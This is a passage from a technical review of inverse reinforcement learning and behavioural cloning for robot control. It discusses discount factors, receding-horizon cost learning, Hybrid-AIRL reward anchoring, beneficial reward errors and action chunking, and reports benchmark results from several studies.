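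The best discount factor was high when data were scarcest, fell with a moderate amount of data, and rose again with more. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, the agent needs a long horizon to work out what to do in the many states the expert never visited.

None of these tasks had continuous actions. For simulated bodies, the results of Orsini and colleagues give little reason to lower the discount factor γ below 0.97. At γ = 0.9, a fall 50 steps ahead has only 0.5% of its full weight. A reward also can't be separated from its discount factor, because shaping terms that cancel at γ = 0.9 no longer cancel at 0.99.

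### Matching the expert a few steps at a time

Instead of discounting the future, an agent can plan only a few steps ahead. In 2022, Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a method that learns a cost, the negative of a reward, by comparing short stretches of behaviour. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It samples many sequences of K actions around the current plan and simulates each one from the agent's present state.
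2. It gives more weight to the sequences with lower learned cost.
3. It lowers the cost of the states in the expert's recordings from that time step onwards, and raises the cost of the states in the weighted simulations.
4. It averages the weighted sequences into a new plan, executes the first action and moves on.

In the regret inequality, a short plan mainly limits the reward error in the states the agent visits, because the planner can't aim for a badly estimated posture more than K steps away. A short plan also increases δ, because the planner can't aim for a good outcome beyond K steps either. On Hopper, planning 5 steps ahead gave a return of only about 1,100. Planning 20 steps ahead gave 3,072 and needed fewer than a million simulator steps to stabilise above 3,000. Planning 100 steps ahead gave almost the same return, 3,083, but took more than ten times as long to reach that level.

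The method needs only the expert's states, plus a simulator that can restart from any state the agent reaches. Xu and colleagues compared it with f-IRL over ten runs per task. They added random noise to the actions in both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's environment. The scores are fractions of the expert's return at the same noise level.

| Task | Receding horizon, no noise | f-IRL, no noise | Receding horizon, high noise | f-IRL, high noise |
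|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Car racing from images | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Without noise, the two methods tie on the walking tasks. Local matching does better with noise, which it models explicitly, and on the car task, where each state is an image of 96 × 96 pixels. The Ant score of 0.91 overstates performance, because high noise reduced the expert's return from 5,759 to 253.

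The theory guarantees that the mismatch between the agent's and the expert's states grows at most linearly with the length of the task. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence over every short stretch is below ε, the total mismatch over T steps is below T√(ε/2), where the maximum possible mismatch is 1. For 1,000 steps, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002. Xu and colleagues also warn that the learned cost may depend on the planner used to learn it.

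### Adding known rewards

More information about the true reward can reduce the error directly. NEAR's added task reward did this for walking and running. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, instead use the true reward of the recorded expert steps, where somebody has measured it. They add a squared-error term to the discriminator's training:

loss = (1 − β) × AIRL's loss + β × E_expert[ (f(s, a) − r(s, a))² ]

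This keeps the learned reward f close to the true reward r along the expert's path. If the expert is nearly optimal, this reduces the E_π*[e] term, because it stops the learned reward from being too low in the states the best policy visits. The learned reward can still be too high elsewhere.

The two parts of the loss can conflict. When AIRL's training succeeds, f is ln 0.8, or −0.22, for an action that the expert chooses 80% of the time, regardless of the environment's reward. If the true reward is 1, no value of f satisfies both parts. In tests on MountainCar, a small task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, setting the weight β to about 0.25 helped, but setting it to 1 hurt.

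Hybrid-AIRL also adds a cloning loss to the policy's training and noise to the agent's actions before they reach the discriminator. The amount of noise varies within each batch, so the discriminator still receives poor actions after the agent has become good. This may help keep the discriminator from forgetting bad behaviour before its reward is frozen.

Silue and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them, with ten runs per task. On Pendulum, Ant, HalfCheetah and three tasks with discrete actions, agents trained on Hybrid-AIRL's rewards did as well as those trained on AIRL's, or better. In two-player poker, an agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand against one trained on the game's payoffs, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths.

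The poker result used no reward anchor, so the method can work without the environment's reward if β is set to 0. Its gains then come from the cloning loss and the noise. The anchor requires true rewards for the demonstrations, which roboticists often don't have. For motion-capture data, someone would have to define them.

### Errors that speed up training

Not every reward error is worth removing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that earn more than the current average. In the simplest version of their setting, each action has its own score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If π(a) is the action's probability and V the average reward, the score changes at the rate

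π(a) × (r(a) − V)

Suppose a good action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.6 and 49%, and a bad one has 0 and 50%. The average reward is 0.304. The good action's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.696 = 0.007, while the mediocre action's rises at 0.49 × 0.296 = 0.145, about 21 times as fast. The policy moves towards the mediocre action and may stay near it for a very long time.

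Suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre action 0. The average falls to 0.01, the good action's score rises at a rate of 0.0099, and the mediocre action's score falls, so the error speeds up learning. In the regret inequality, the error reduces δ after a fixed amount of training. It couldn't help an agent that always found the exact optimum, because that agent would have no regret when trained on the true reward.

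Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make almost no difference. A wrong reward usually does no harm if it is below the policy's initial average reward and the action isn't the best one, because training moves away from that action anyway. A wrong reward for a very improbable action also has little effect, but only for a limited time. Their upper bound on the action's initial probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. If rewards are wrong by at most 1 and policies may differ by at most 0.1, that probability must be below about 0.000009 for one unit of training time and 0.0000000004 for two.

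The proofs cover only a single decision with a finite list of options and exact gradients. A humanoid's actions also change which states come next, so a mediocre posture can be a necessary step towards a good one. A humanoid getting up has to pass through a crouch, for example, so a reward of 0 for crouching could keep it on the floor. Using the effect deliberately would also require knowing which behaviour is mediocre, which takes information about the true reward. The effect might help explain why some Adroit agents in the SR-Reward study scored higher with the learned reward than with the true one, but nobody has tested this.

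### When to learn no reward

Behavioural cloning has no reward error because it doesn't use a reward. It makes sense when copying the expert's actions is easier than estimating a reward and optimising it. The strongest argument against it in continuous control comes from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), which proves that errors grow exponentially for smooth, deterministic policies. The result applies to every method that learns only from expert recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. Learning a reward from the same recordings therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the agent can also act in the environment or has other data.

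For example, suppose a robot deviates from the expert's path by x, and the physics alone shrinks that deviation to 0.9x at each step. The expert's corrections shrink it further, to 0.5x, but a clone that has learned the wrong correction might increase it to 1.1x. If the recordings contain only deviations of about 0.001, the clone's actions are wrong by just 0.0006 on that data, so its training error is very low. After 100 steps in use, however, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14.

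*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proposes two changes that avoid exponential error growth under different conditions. In *action chunking*, the policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. In the example, this prevents the clone's wrong correction from feeding back at every step. If the planned actions hardly depend on the initial deviation, the physics shrinks that deviation to 35% of its original size over ten steps.

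Executing actions in chunks relies on physics that is stable without corrections. If a balancing humanoid's lean grows by 5% per step when uncorrected, it grows by 63% over a ten-step chunk. The robot also can't respond to a push until the chunk ends. For unstable systems, the remedy is to disturb the expert during recording so that the data include its corrections of larger deviations. This requires access to the expert and, on a real robot, a safe way to disturb it.

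Interaction also helps, because an online agent can learn to recover from its own mistakes. The learned reward has to be higher for recovery than for failure, but it doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. The benefit should be greatest when demonstrations are few or the agent can't copy the expert. With a single Humanoid trajectory, for instance, behavioural cloning failed while the online maximum-likelihood method matched the expert. Cloning also did consistently badly when Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested learners that couldn't reproduce the expert's behaviour.

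The case for a learned reward is much weaker when data are plentiful. On HalfCheetah, cloning reached only 37% of the expert's return with 5,000 demonstrations in the conservative offline study, but it matched the expert in the SR-Reward study, where data were plentiful. In Xu and colleagues' gridworlds, one of the two algorithms also made few errors at very short horizons once expert data were abundant, because it could match the expert's action in each state. A team that has many demonstrations, a robot that can reproduce them and no plan to reuse the reward should therefore try cloning first, with action chunks if the physics is stable.
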